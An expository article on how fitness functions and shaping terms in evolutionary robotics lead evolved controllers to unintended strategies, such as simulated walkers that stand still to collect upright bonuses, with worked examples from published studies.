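# Reward shaping and unintended strategies in evolved robot controllers

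## How a robot controller is evolved and scored

Evolutionary robotics designs robots, and especially the programs that control them, through a process modelled on natural selection. A computer scores many candidates on their behaviour, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. A simulated walking robot that earns points for every second it has not fallen can evolve to stand still, because standing is the safest way to stay up and earns points without any steps.

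The designer of such a robot wanted it to walk and chose a score that seemed to go with walking. In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, a survey focused on real robots, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) write that designers usually know what task they want done but not how the robot will do it. That makes evolution appealing, because working out how by hand gets very hard as robots and environments grow more complicated. But anything the designer cares about and leaves out of the score has no influence on which candidates win.

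### The loop

A controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. In the work Nelson and colleagues surveyed, about 40 per cent of controllers were neural networks and about 30 per cent were evolvable computer programs. Evolution acts on a genome, a list of numbers from which the computer builds the controller. For a neural network, these numbers are mostly the connection strengths.

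A run normally starts from random genomes. *Evolutionary robotics* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2015) describes how each one is tested. The computer translates the genome into a controller, puts the robot (real or simulated) into its environment, lets it act for a while, and calculates a fitness value from what it did. This trial is called an episode. The algorithm then chooses parents by fitness and produces children from them by mutation, which alters numbers at random, and often by crossover, which combines parts of two parents' genomes. The children go through the same trial, and the cycle repeats until a controller is good enough or the run reaches its limit on trials.

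Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, evolved controllers for a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5 cm across. The robot had to cross a small arena to a patch of floor that switched on a lamp, then drive back and wait beneath the lamp. Each controller was a network of 12 neurons and 144 connections. In the conventional version of the experiment, the genome gave each connection five bits, one for its sign and four for its strength. The population held 100 genomes. Each controller drove the robot for 500 cycles of a tenth of a second. The 20 best were then copied five times each, with a 5 per cent chance of mutation at every bit. The best controllers took more than 100 generations to reach a fitness of about 0.5, which means they spent about half the episode under the lit lamp. The population size and number of generations were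 ordinary for the period. Nelson and colleagues found that much of the research used populations of 20 to 100 and that most tasks needed 20 to 300 generations.

### One number per episode

Floreano and Urzelai used a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of separate genomes, and selection decides which of them have descendants. An evolution strategy, in the simple form common with neural networks, keeps a single genome θ, a vector of real numbers, and tries out n random perturbations of it. If perturbation ε_i (scaled by a small number σ) leads to fitness F_i, and the average over all n trials is F̄, the update is

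$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\bar F)\,\varepsilon_i$$

where α sets the size of the step. Perturbations that scored above average pull θ towards themselves and those below average push it away. The two methods can therefore end up in different places on the same score. A genetic algorithm can carry a walking lineage and a standing lineage side by side for some generations. An evolution strategy has one current genome and moves it by the averaged result of its neighbours, so a strategy that works only with very exact weights tends to lose out to one that survives small changes.

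What they share matters more here. Both normally receive one number for a whole episode. That number often has a finer structure underneath: Nelson and colleagues write most of the functions they survey as an average over time steps,

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} f(t)$$

with f(t) the score at time t and N the number of steps. But only F reaches the selection step. Reinforcement learning, the other main way of training a controller by trial and error, usually works with the reward at each step and uses its timing to estimate which actions led to it. An evolutionary algorithm of the usual kind has no such record. If one robot collects 50 points by standing for the full episode and another collects 50 by striding off and toppling over, they are equally good parents.

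### Why designers add terms

The fitness function is the formula that produces the number. Each component of it is a fitness term (in reinforcement learning, a reward component), such as speed or a deduction for collisions. Shaping terms are fitness terms that reward something other than the task outcome in order to guide the search. If the task is to reach a lamp, points for facing the lamp are a shaping term. A task measure directly measures what the designer wants, such as metres walked, and an experimenter can record it whether or not the fitness function includes it. The robot that stands still has high fitness but a task measure of zero.

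Using the task measure alone as the fitness function can fail in the first generation, a difficulty known as the bootstrap problem. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a robot that must find objects and carry them to a nest, scored by the number of objects at the nest when time runs out. A random controller cannot steer, recognise an object or find its way back to the nest. If the objects are sparse, every controller in the population scores zero, so selection has no differences to act on and evolution never starts.

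A bare task score does not always fail in this way. Floreano and Urzelai did not reward their Khepera for avoiding walls, driving straight or finding the switch. The robot earned a point for each cycle under the lit lamp, and zero if it did not complete the sequence, yet most versions of the experiment evolved successfully. In the one version that failed, all the connections entering a neuron had to share a single fixed strength, and fitness stayed at zero throughout. Whether a score can get evolution going therefore depends on the controller and the arena as well as the formula, because some random genome in the first few generations must score above the rest.

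When no random controllers deliver an object, a shaping term can still rank them by how close they come to one. Yet Floreano and Urzelai warn that extra terms can also make the bootstrap problem worse, and that the designer must decide how to weight and combine them. Both claims can be true, depending on how the terms are combined. Nelson and colleagues summarise a fitness function for a walking robot that multiplied four quantities: leg strides, freedom from motor overload, balance, and keeping the belly off the floor. A robot that scores zero on any of these scores zero overall. The robot still evolved efficient gaits within fifty generations, but other groups evolved comparable gaits from scores that measured only the result, which leaves some doubt about how much the extra factors contributed.

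Doncieux (2014), in *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics*, distinguishes two roles that a fitness function plays at once, defining the goal and guiding the search. Doncieux and Mouret (2014), in *Beyond black-box optimization*, classified published techniques by these roles. A "goal refiner" adds a requirement that changes which solution is best, while a "process helper" speeds up the search without changing the best solution. Designers mostly intend shaping terms as process helpers, but a term can change the best solution whatever the designer intended. If the bonus for facing the lamp is large enough, the best possible controller may be one that faces the lamp and doesn't move.

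### How much the designer writes into the score

Nelson and colleagues sorted fitness functions into seven classes by how much prior knowledge of the solution each contains. The examples below are theirs, slightly condensed.

| Class | Prior knowledge | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | The controller learns to reproduce the recorded sensor readings and motor commands of a robot that a person drove |
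| Behavioural | High | Points for driving fast, straight and clear of walls |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Points first for leaving one wall, then for approaching a target, then for approaching a triangle and avoiding a rectangle |
| Tailored | Moderate | Points for reaching a lamp, plus points for facing it |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | The arena gets harder during evolution, with more obstacles and fewer lamps |
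| Competitive | Very low to moderate | A predator robot and a prey robot evolve against each other |
| Aggregate | Very low | The number of objects at the nest when the trial ends |

Behavioural and tailored functions were by far the largest group, and designers arrived at them by trial and error. A much-copied behavioural function came from Floreano and Mondada, who evolved a Khepera to drive around a looped corridor:

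$$f=\text{mean}(v_l,v_r)\,\bigl(1-\sqrt{|v_l-v_r|}\bigr)\,(1-s)$$

Here v_l and v_r are the speeds of the left and right wheels and s is the reading of the most strongly activated proximity sensor. The first factor rewards speed, the second falls when the robot turns, and the third falls near a wall. In a follow-up, the researchers dropped the second factor and gave the robot a simulated battery that ran down, with a charging station beside a lamp. The formula had no term for recharging, but a robot with a flat battery stops and scores nothing, so the controllers evolved to go back and recharge. Behaviour therefore depends on the environment as well as the formula.

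The survey was concerned with how much of the solution evolution had to find, so its classification measures that rather than the risk of an unwanted strategy. The two are not necessarily correlated. A purely behavioural function may prescribe a great deal and still contain no term that measures the task, in which case its designer is relying on the prescribed behaviour to produce the result. For example, Ziegler and Banzhaf evolved obstacle avoidance by minimising a function that Nelson and colleagues give in the survey as |v_l − v_r|. Under this formula, a robot that never moves gets a perfect score. The evolved robots did move, and since the survey simplifies some of its formulas, the original set-up may well have ruled out standing still by other means.

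Floreano and Urzelai proposed a different map, which they call fitness space. It has three axes, and they illustrate it largely with walking robots.

- **Functional to behavioural.** A functional score checks the inner workings, such as whether the controller's leg signals oscillate at a chosen frequency. A behavioural score checks the effect, such as distance covered. The first gives gaits close to what the designer had in mind but misses a fault in the body; the second adapts to the fault, but the robot may crawl when the designer wanted it to walk.
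- **External to internal.** An external score needs equipment outside the robot, such as an overhead camera that tracks its position. An internal score uses only what the robot can sense.
- **Explicit to implicit.** This is the quantity of constraints the designer imposes, and the number of terms serves as a rough count.

The two papers use "behavioural" differently. Floreano and Urzelai call distance covered "behavioural" because it is an effect of behaviour. Nelson and colleagues reserve the word for terms about how the robot moves, and would call distance an aggregate term if distance is the task. The number of terms in a fitness function is also a weak guide to how much the designer has prescribed, as Ziegler and Banzhaf's single-term function shows.

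In their account of fitness space, Floreano and Urzelai imagine a legged robot that could evolve an unintended strategy. The robot earns points for current sent to its motors and for keeping its belly off the ground. Both quantities are internal, easy to sense, and associated with walking. They expect that the robot might well "dance without covering much forward distance".

### Three kinds of surprise

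A dancing robot is an example of an unintended strategy, a behaviour that scores well in a way the designer did not foresee, whether or not it also does the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such results from across evolutionary computing and sorts them into four groups. Three concern how the score relates to the designer's intention, and the fourth covers resemblances to living organisms.

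In some cases the score was misspecified, so a behaviour could earn points under the rules as written without doing what the designer intended. Simulated creatures scored on speed, for instance, grew tall and toppled over. The clearest example involves software rather than robots. Researchers used GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to faulty software, on a broken sorting program, and their tests checked whether the output was in order. The evolved program passed by always returning an empty list, which counts as sorted.

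In another case, the fault was in the simulator, not in the reward for movement. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied creatures in a simulation that used coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Creatures with only a few cells began to win. With such coarse steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program registered a collision, and the force that pushed them back out made the creature vibrate across the floor. The researchers fixed the problem by changing the physics and setting a larger minimum body size.

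The remaining group consists of valid solutions that nobody expected. Watson and Ficici built small robots with two wheels and two light sensors and evolved them to approach a lamp. In the textbook solution, each sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers smoothly towards the light. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards it in eccentric loops. Spinning robots coped better with high motor speeds and with differences between individual robots, and they got stuck in corners less often. Evolution was also much more likely to find spinning, because a far larger share of possible genomes produce it than the delicate balance of the textbook design.

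The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A misspecified score must be rewritten and a faulty simulator must be patched, but a valid surprise may need no fix. A case can also fit more than one category. Moriarty and Miikkulainen found that a simulated robot arm was taking five times as long as before to evolve a reaching movement. A bug had disabled its main motor, and the arm was swinging its elbow to turn the whole robot by inertia. Lehman and colleagues classify this case as a bug, but the arm did reach its targets.

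None of this shows how often evolution produces unintended strategies. Lehman and colleagues put out a call on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. They say that a gap between the intended and the actual score is probably the most common source of surprise, but that is the impression of experienced practitioners, and they suggest a survey to find out how common surprise is. A single anecdote shows only that "it is possible to obtain this result", as Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues put it. The ordinary research literature instead favors successes. Nelson and colleagues note that most of the papers they reviewed report success, and that most attempts that produced no working controller were probably never published.

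## How adding a term changes which behaviour wins

Selection compares controllers with one another, so a new fitness term matters only if it pays some of them more than others. Suppose controller A is ahead of controller B, with fitness F_A against F_B, and the designer adds a term g with weight w. B overtakes A if

$$w\,(g_B-g_A) > F_A-F_B$$

Behaviour B overtakes behaviour A only if the new term raises B's score more than A's, by a margin larger than A's previous lead. A term that adds the same amount to every controller's score doesn't change the ranking, however large the amount. A tiny term can reverse the order of two controllers with nearly equal scores, and most controllers have nearly equal scores in the first generations of a run because none of them can do the task.

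Some algorithms respond to the size of fitness scores as well as their ranking. In roulette-wheel selection, a controller's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, so scores of 2 and 1 give odds of two to one. Adding 10 to both scores shrinks the odds to 12 to 11, so even a constant bonus weakens selection. An evolution strategy that subtracts the average score from each trial's score is unaffected by a constant bonus, but a heavily weighted term that varies from trial to trial can still dominate the other terms.

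### Sums and products

The much-copied score for driving around a corridor comes from Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*. In their notation it is

$$f = V\,\bigl(1-\sqrt{\Delta v}\bigr)\,(1-i)$$

V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the absolute difference between their signed speeds, and i is the strongest proximity reading. Each is on a scale from 0 to 1. Backward rotation counts as much as forward, so the function has two equal maxima, one for each direction of travel.

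Each factor blocks a different way of scoring without going anywhere useful. Without the speed factor V, a robot standing still in open space gets a perfect score, because its wheels turn equally fast (at zero) and no sensor detects a wall. Without the straightness factor, a robot can spin on the spot at full speed, since wheels turning in opposite directions still count as fast. A robot scored only on speed and straightness can drive into a wall and keep scoring as long as its wheels slip.

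Floreano and Mondada kept all three factors throughout this experiment, so these predictions come from the formula and were not tested. The relevant behaviours did appear, though. In the first generations most robots rotated in place, while the best ones crept straight ahead at about 2 mm/s, out of a possible 80 mm/s. Creeping won because a robot that spins perfectly on the spot at full speed has Δv = 1 and scores zero, whereas a slow, straight robot keeps nearly all of its small V. By about the 50th generation the best robots were driving smooth laps. They never went faster than 48 mm/s, even when the researchers continued to generation 200. The robot read its sensors only every 300 ms, and at top speed it would have travelled 24 mm between readings in passages 8 to 12 cm wide.

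Adding the factors instead of multiplying them changes which behaviour wins. In this illustrative comparison, the moving robot has V = 0.4, Δv = 0.04 and i = 0.3.

| Robot | V | 1 − √Δv | 1 − i | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle in open space | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Spinning on the spot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Pressed against a wall, wheels turning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Moving along the corridor | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.224 | 1.9 |

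The mover is the only robot with a nonzero score under the product, but it comes last under the sum, because a sum lets a robot make up for a zero on one term with full marks on the others. In the product, each unit of extra speed adds (1 − √Δv)(1 − i) to the score, which is zero for a robot that is spinning or touching a wall.

No choice of positive weights in the sum makes this mover score highest. An average of the other three robots' factors, counting the idle one for 50 per cent, the one at the wall for 30 per cent and the spinner for 20 per cent, gives speed 0.5, straightness 0.8 and clearance 0.7. The mover equals that average on straightness and clearance but is slower, so its total is below the same average of the other robots' totals. At least one of the three must therefore beat it.

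A better mover can win on a sum. With V = 0.6, Δv = 0.01 and i = 0.2, the factors add up to 2.3 and the other robots stay at 2.0. But evolution usually reaches good movers by way of mediocre ones, and the sum eliminates those. (Pareto selection, which compares controllers term by term, would keep the mediocre mover, since no other robot in the table matches it on every factor.)

The score also depends on when the designer multiplies the factors. A robot that stands still for half the episode and spins at full speed for the other half scores zero throughout if the designer multiplies the factors at each time step. If the designer averages each factor over the episode before multiplying, the same robot scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, slightly more than the mover's 0.224.

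A product protects only against failures that one of its factors measures. The dancing robot that Floreano and Urzelai imagined earned the sum of motor current and belly clearance. Multiplying the two would eliminate a robot that stands with its motors off. It would not eliminate the dancer, which does well on both. They also described a mixed function,

$$f_1 = 2a + b\,d$$

where a scores the leg controller for oscillating at a chosen frequency, b is distance covered and d scores keeping the belly clear. Distance counts only when the belly is clear, as in any product. But a robot that swings its legs at the right frequency and goes nowhere still collects 2a. Floreano and Urzelai expected f₁ to give efficient gaits, at the price of more generations and a larger population. They warn that each further term can add local optima, which are strategies that beat all their near variants without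 being the best available.

In *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, Wales, Wells and Meeden evolved a simulated Khepera to travel through a labyrinth, a single winding passage with no branches. Their first score multiplied speed, straightness and "centredness", which was high when the sensors on both sides gave equal readings, then subtracted a penalty for each collision. Despite the multiplication, they report "numerous loopholes" through which simpler, unwanted behaviours scored well. Each repair made the formula more unwieldy. The subtraction is also a weak point because it brings back a sum, so a robot that moves clumsily and often collides can score below zero, less than a motionless robot.

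The second score left out the centredness factor and kept speed, straightness and the deduction for collisions. Few controllers completed the course under the first score. Under the second, controllers that had evolved in a labyrinth with turns of many different angles did well in all three test labyrinths, but those from simpler labyrinths did not. A third score counted only the area covered, on a grid with squares half the width of the robot. Under this score, many robots weaved from side to side down the corridor, because a winding path crosses more squares than a straight one. There were only four runs for each combination of score and labyrinth, so the size of these differences is uncertain, but the weaving can be explained without statistics because it follows directly from the way the program counted area.

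### Weights and episode length

When a score accumulates over time, the length of the episode also affects the result. Take a walking robot in an episode of 1,000 time steps that ends early if it falls, with a bonus of 1 for every time step it stays upright. The figures are again illustrative, but the walking tasks supplied with the PyBullet physics simulator include a bonus of this type. Standing still for the whole episode earns 1,000. A walker gains 1.5 per time step for forward progress, pays 0.8 in energy costs and falls at step 400, so it earns

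$$400\times(1+1.5-0.8)=680$$

On progress alone the walker would have won by 600 to 0.

Neither the energy cost nor the bonus reverses the result by itself. With only the cost, the walker wins by 280 to 0, and with only the bonus, the two robots tie at 1,000. Together, the two terms put the standing robot ahead, so a designer who tested each term separately against these two robots would not have seen the walker lose.

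To get the general condition, let b be the bonus, g the gain from progress and c the cost, all per time step. The episode lasts T time steps and the walker falls after τ of them. The walker wins if (b + g − c)τ > bT, which rearranges to

$$(g-c)\,\tau > b\,(T-\tau)$$

The left side is the walker's net reward from walking, and the right side is the total bonus it loses by falling early. In the example, these are 280 and 600, so the walker loses. It would win if the designer cut the bonus per time step below about 0.47, or if the walker stayed up for at least 589 time steps.

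For a walker that never falls, τ equals T and the right-hand side is zero, because both robots receive the same bonus. The bonus therefore affects the ranking only while walkers still fall, which is when the designer wanted it to help. An energy penalty can do harm at any stage, because if c is larger than g, standing still beats even a walker with perfect balance.

Changing the episode length, T, can also change which behaviour wins. In an episode of 500 time steps, the standing robot earns 500 and loses to the walker, which earns 680. The standing robot wins if the episode lasts more than 680 time steps. A designer who lengthens the episode to give good walkers more time can therefore make standing still the winning behaviour without changing the formula or its weights.

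Dividing the total by the number of time steps survived puts the walker ahead of the robot that stands still, by 1.7 to 1, but a robot no longer loses anything by falling. One that throws itself forward, gains 5 per time step and lands on its face after ten steps averages 5.2 and beats both. Dividing by the fixed length T avoids this, but it only rescales the original totals, so standing still wins, as before.

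### Which strategy evolution finds first

So far the comparison has assumed that both strategies are in the population. Often one of them isn't. If a share p of all genomes produces some strategy, the chance that a first generation of n random genomes contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A random population of 100 genomes has a 99.4 per cent chance of containing a strategy that 5 per cent of possible genomes produce, but only about a 1 per cent chance of containing one that 0.01 per cent produce.

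A strategy that appears early has a large advantage. When the best 20 of 100 genomes leave five copies each, as in Floreano and Urzelai's experiments, a genome that outperforms the rest can have 5 descendants after one generation, 25 after two and the entire population after three, provided mutation does not spoil its advantage. A rarer strategy that appears later has to compete in its crudest form against a common one that has already improved over several generations.

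The light-seeking robots that spun towards a lamp instead of steering are the best-known case of evolution settling on a strategy that may be easier to find. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, put eight robots, each 12 cm across, in a pen with a lamp in the middle. The robots exchanged mutated copies of their weights by infrared, and those that had often reached the lamp sent more copies and accepted fewer. Only reaching the lamp earned credit, so no shaping term could have pushed the result towards spinning. In many runs the robots still converged on looping, always turning in the same direction and tightening or widening the curve according to the light.

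Watson and colleagues offer several hypotheses to explain the looping. It may take up more of the search space, survive mutation better, or simply perform better, because the robots sampled their light sensors so infrequently that the hand-built steering controller often overshot at high motor speeds. Lehman and colleagues later presented looping's larger share of the search space as a finding rather than a hypothesis.

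The network is small enough that part of this can be checked by counting its possible settings. Its only sensory input is one bit, which is on when the left light sensor is brighter than the right. Each motor's speed is one weight, plus a second weight when the bit is on. The two motors therefore have four weights with 16 possible values each, which gives 65,536 settings. In about 70 per cent of them, the robot turns in the same direction whichever sensor is brighter. In only 10 per cent, it always turns towards the brighter side, as steering requires. The 70 per cent is an upper limit for looping, because a looping robot also has to tighten its curve at the right moments, and many of those settings must fail to do so.

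Looping was probably easier to find, even though the runs did not start from random settings. Every weight began at zero and changed by at most one at a time, so settings close to zero mattered more than the full range. But the direction of a turn depends on which motor is faster, which depends on differences between weights rather than their size, and the same imbalance appears when only weights of −1, 0 and 1 are counted. It is less clear whether being easier to find decided the outcome, because looping also seems to have worked better and no experiment separated the two advantages.

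An added term is dangerous if it rewards a common strategy. A controller that spins the robot is easy to find by chance, as Floreano and Mondada's first generations show, and so is one that holds every joint still if the body balances by itself. A walking gait is harder to find because several joints must move in the right order. Lehman and colleagues make the same point about loopholes, which are often easier for evolution to exploit than the intended behaviour is to achieve. A bonus can therefore determine which strategy takes over the population without changing the best possible controller. In the terms of Doncieux and Mouret's *Beyond black-box optimization*, such a bonus is not a goal refiner, but it does not help the process either.

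### Shaping terms that cancel over an episode

Reinforcement learning has a theorem about added terms that are guaranteed to leave the best solution alone. It uses the word policy for the rule that turns situations into actions, which for a robot is what the controller computes. A state s is a complete description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to a lamp. When the robot goes from state s to state s′, the shaping term pays

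$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the learner reduces the weight of later rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this addition never changes which policies are optimal, whatever Φ is. They also proved a converse. Any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is harmless too.)

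*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, illustrates the problem that potential-based shaping solves. A simulated soccer player rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again. If touching the ball is instead a state with higher potential, the player gains reward when it makes contact and loses the same amount when it lets go (with γ = 1), so repeating the cycle earns no net reward.

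The theorem concerns the best policy, whereas evolution has to rank a population of imperfect ones. What happens to that ranking is easy to derive. An evolutionary algorithm normally adds up the score without discounting, so set γ = 1. Over an episode that runs from state s₀ to state s_N, the shaping terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If all controllers start from the same states and the final potential is fixed, the shaping term adds the same constant to every controller's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The term can therefore neither mislead selection by rank nor guide it. For example, if every robot in a foraging experiment delivers zero objects, they all remain tied after the designer adds the shaping.

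Parts of this result are standard in reinforcement learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that potential-based shaping does not change how policies rank by return (the total reward from an episode), provided the last state of an episode has a potential of zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) concludes that when the final potential is zero and only reaching the goal is rewarded, all attempts that miss the goal have the same return, so the learner cannot tell from their returns how close it came.

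No published work in evolutionary computation seems to state how potential-based shaping affects selection. *EvIL* (2024), a paper on evolution strategies for imitation learning, comes closest. It corrects the shaping term at the last step so that the shaping rewards cancel out, and notes that every policy's total reward is then the same as without shaping. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a different use of potential-based shaping, in which evolution designs the shaping term by tuning the weights of a network that computes the potential.

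Many reinforcement learners keep Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each state. Potential-based shaping helps these learners by giving them a good first guess at those values. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with the shaping terms makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values already include the potential. An evolutionary algorithm that receives one number per episode discards the step-by-step record and has no Q-values to initialize.

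An evolutionary experiment can easily break the conditions for cancellation, for example by copying the formula from reinforcement learning with γ at 0.99 and then adding up the shaping rewards without discounting. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to a lamp in centimetres. A robot that stands still 100 cm away receives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point per time step, or 1,000 points over 1,000 time steps. A robot that drives to the lamp at 1 cm per time step and waits there receives only about 150 points from the same term. The term therefore accidentally rewards standing still, and the reward is larger the further the robot stays from the lamp. Setting γ to 1 removes this reward.

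Different starting positions cause a milder problem. The starting potential stays in the total, so if the final potential is fixed at zero, a robot that begins 100 cm from the lamp gets 80 points more than one that begins 20 cm away, whatever either of them does. Floreano and Urzelai's robots began each trial at a random position, as robots in many experiments do. Testing all controllers from the same set of starting positions solves this, as does setting the starting potential to zero as well. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) finds that under that condition the total return is identical with and without shaping.

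The most important exception occurs when a trial ends at a time limit and the final potential is not corrected. The term Φ(s_N) then remains in the score and rewards the robot for the state in which it finishes. If the potential is minus the distance to the nest, this can guide evolution, because a foraging robot that ends 10 cm from the nest ranks above one that ends 200 cm away even if neither has delivered anything. It can also reverse the ranking. Suppose an object is worth 10 points and each centimetre from the nest costs 1. A robot that delivers one object and ends 30 cm away scores −20, so it loses to a robot that ends at the nest without delivering anything and scores 0.

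Under rank-based selection on total score, a potential-based term therefore gives guidance only when it no longer cancels, and it can then also change the winner. It still has an advantage over a reward given at every time step, because its total can never exceed the difference between the highest and lowest potential, however long the episode lasts or however often the robot goes back and forth. If the arena is 200 cm long and each centimetre changes the score by 0.04 points, the largest possible difference in final position is worth 8 points, which is less than the reward for delivering one object. Final position can then rank robots that have delivered the same number of objects but can never outweigh a delivery. A bonus for staying upright has no such limit, because it grows with every time step the robot remains standing.

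## Bonuses for staying upright and robots that stand still

The walking robots that come with the PyBullet simulator earn this kind of unlimited bonus at every time step they stay upright. In *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019) trained five of these robots with two methods, an evolution strategy and a reinforcement learner. The evolution strategy collected more reward on four of the five robots, and in most of its runs on those four, the robot ended up standing still.

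### Five robots and six reward terms

The hopper is a single leg with 3 motorised joints. The half-cheetah and the two-legged Walker2D have 6 each. These three cannot lean sideways, whereas the four-legged ant (8 joints) and the humanoid (17) can. At each time step, the controller receives 15 to 44 numbers describing the robot's posture, joint movements and foot contacts, and sets a torque for every joint. A trial lasts up to 1,000 time steps but ends early if the torso drops too low, except for the half-cheetah, whose trials always run to the end.

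PyBullet's designers wrote the rewards with reinforcement learning in mind. Each is a weighted sum of six terms.

| Term | What it measures at each time step | Weight, humanoid | Weight, other robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Speed towards the destination | 1 | 1 |
| Upright bonus | Constant while the robot stays up | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Electricity cost | Motor action times joint speed, averaged over the joints | −8.5 | −2.0 |
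| Stall cost | Squared motor action, averaged over the joints | −0.425 | −0.1 |
| Joint-limit cost | Number of joints at the end of their range | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Falling | Fixed charge for a fall | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A robot that settles into a balanced pose with its motors nearly idle loses almost no points to the electricity and stall penalties. It collects close to 1,000 points per trial, or close to 2,000 if it is a humanoid.

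The evolution strategy was OpenAI-ES, which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. It uses the Adam optimiser to set the size of each step and shrinks all the weights slightly each generation. Pagliuca and colleagues tested 40 perturbed genomes per generation in one trial each, but for the humanoid they tested 500 in three trials each.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the reinforcement learner, explores by varying the robot's actions instead. Its network outputs an average torque for each joint, and the robot applies a torque drawn at random from around that average. The algorithm updates both the network's weights and the amount of randomness every 2,048 time steps. The OpenAI-ES robots also had random noise in their actions, but with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

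Each method had ten runs of 50 million time steps on each robot, although a table later in the paper gives 100 million for the humanoid. For the four smaller robots, 50 million steps are enough for at least 1,250 generations.

### More reward, less walking

OpenAI-ES earned more reward than PPO on the hopper, the half-cheetah, the ant and Walker2D, but less on the humanoid. Pagliuca and colleagues also recorded how many metres each robot travelled towards its destination, and PPO's robots travelled much farther. They published both results as curves, without final numbers.

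The evolved robots' behaviour explained the mismatch. In most runs on the four smaller robots, OpenAI-ES had found a posture that the robot could hold without moving. The humanoid moved on the spot to delay its fall for as long as possible. OpenAI-ES had therefore optimised the reward better than PPO on four robots, because its motionless robots received more reward than PPO's walking ones.

Standing still was a local optimum, because a robot that walked well could earn more reward. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained the same four robots on PyBullet's default tasks with TD3, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The average reward per trial was 2,300 for the hopper, 2,459 for Walker2D, 2,808 for the half-cheetah and 3,422 for the ant. A motionless robot cannot get more than 1,000, so most of this reward must have come from moving. Walking was still the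 best strategy with the bonus for staying upright, but the bonus made it harder for the evolution strategy to reach.

The robots may have got stuck standing still because falling early lost them some of the bonus. Once the current genome produces a stable posture, many perturbations that make the robot move also make it fall. Those perturbations score below average, so the next update moves the genome away from them, even if they contained the beginnings of a step.

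*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) had already reported the problem in MuJoCo, another physics simulator with a similar set of robots. Its method is closely related to OpenAI-ES. It tries random changes to the weights in both directions and moves towards the better ones. The controllers are linear, so each torque is a weighted sum of sensor readings. With the standard bonuses, the method found controllers that stood still for 1,000 time steps. Mania and colleagues argue that the bonus steers the search away from controllers that fall early, which the search has to go through to discover walking.

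They solved the problem by subtracting the bonus during training and restoring it for the final evaluation. The MuJoCo humanoid gets 5 points per time step for staying up, so the bonus can contribute at most 5,000 to a trial. Their best humanoids averaged more than 11,500, which leaves at least 6,500 for movement. Across 100 random seeds, however, some humanoids moved in ways a designer would not have wanted, such as hopping on one leg, walking backwards or moving in a swirl.

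Mania and colleagues also point out that the bonus can account for most or all of the reward at which other researchers had counted the humanoid task as solved, which was 2,500 or 5,280 in published results. A humanoid gets 2,500 by standing for half a trial. The bonus for a full trial is 5,000, and a humanoid that topples forward at the last moment gets more than that.

Yet the same kind of bonus does not always trap an evolution strategy. Pagliuca and colleagues also ran OpenAI-ES on the MuJoCo robots with the standard bonuses. The hopper averaged 3,284 points and Walker2D averaged 5,087. MuJoCo's bonus for these two robots is 1 per time step, so they must have moved a good deal. The humanoid's average of 5,661 is harder to interpret because it is only 661 above the maximum bonus.

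Several differences could explain why these robots moved and those of Mania and colleagues stood still. Pagliuca and colleagues used neural networks and restricted the hopper's motors to ten possible settings, a technique that Mania and colleagues describe as a way to encourage exploration. MuJoCo also weights speed and effort differently from PyBullet, so a bonus of 1 per time step may not have the same influence in both simulators. Neither paper isolates the cause.

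### Redesigning the reward robot by robot

Pagliuca and colleagues next tried to design rewards that suited OpenAI-ES. They started by rewarding only speed towards the destination. This was enough for the hopper and Walker2D to learn to travel well.

The half-cheetah did badly in some runs because it didn't use all its joints properly. With the standard reward's penalty of 0.1 for each joint at its limit, it moved effectively in all ten runs.

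With those two terms, the ant walked in only some of its runs. In the others, it slid forward and fell, or stayed still. This version had no upright bonus, so such a bonus cannot be the only cause of standing still. The joint-limit penalty may have contributed, because an ant that never moves scores zero while one that thrashes can score less. The researchers then added an upright bonus of 0.01 and a stall cost of 0.01, and the ant performed well in every run. Over a full trial, that bonus totals 10 points instead of the standard 1,000. This is enough to affect which of two barely moving ants scores higher, but too little to outweigh the reward for a working gait.

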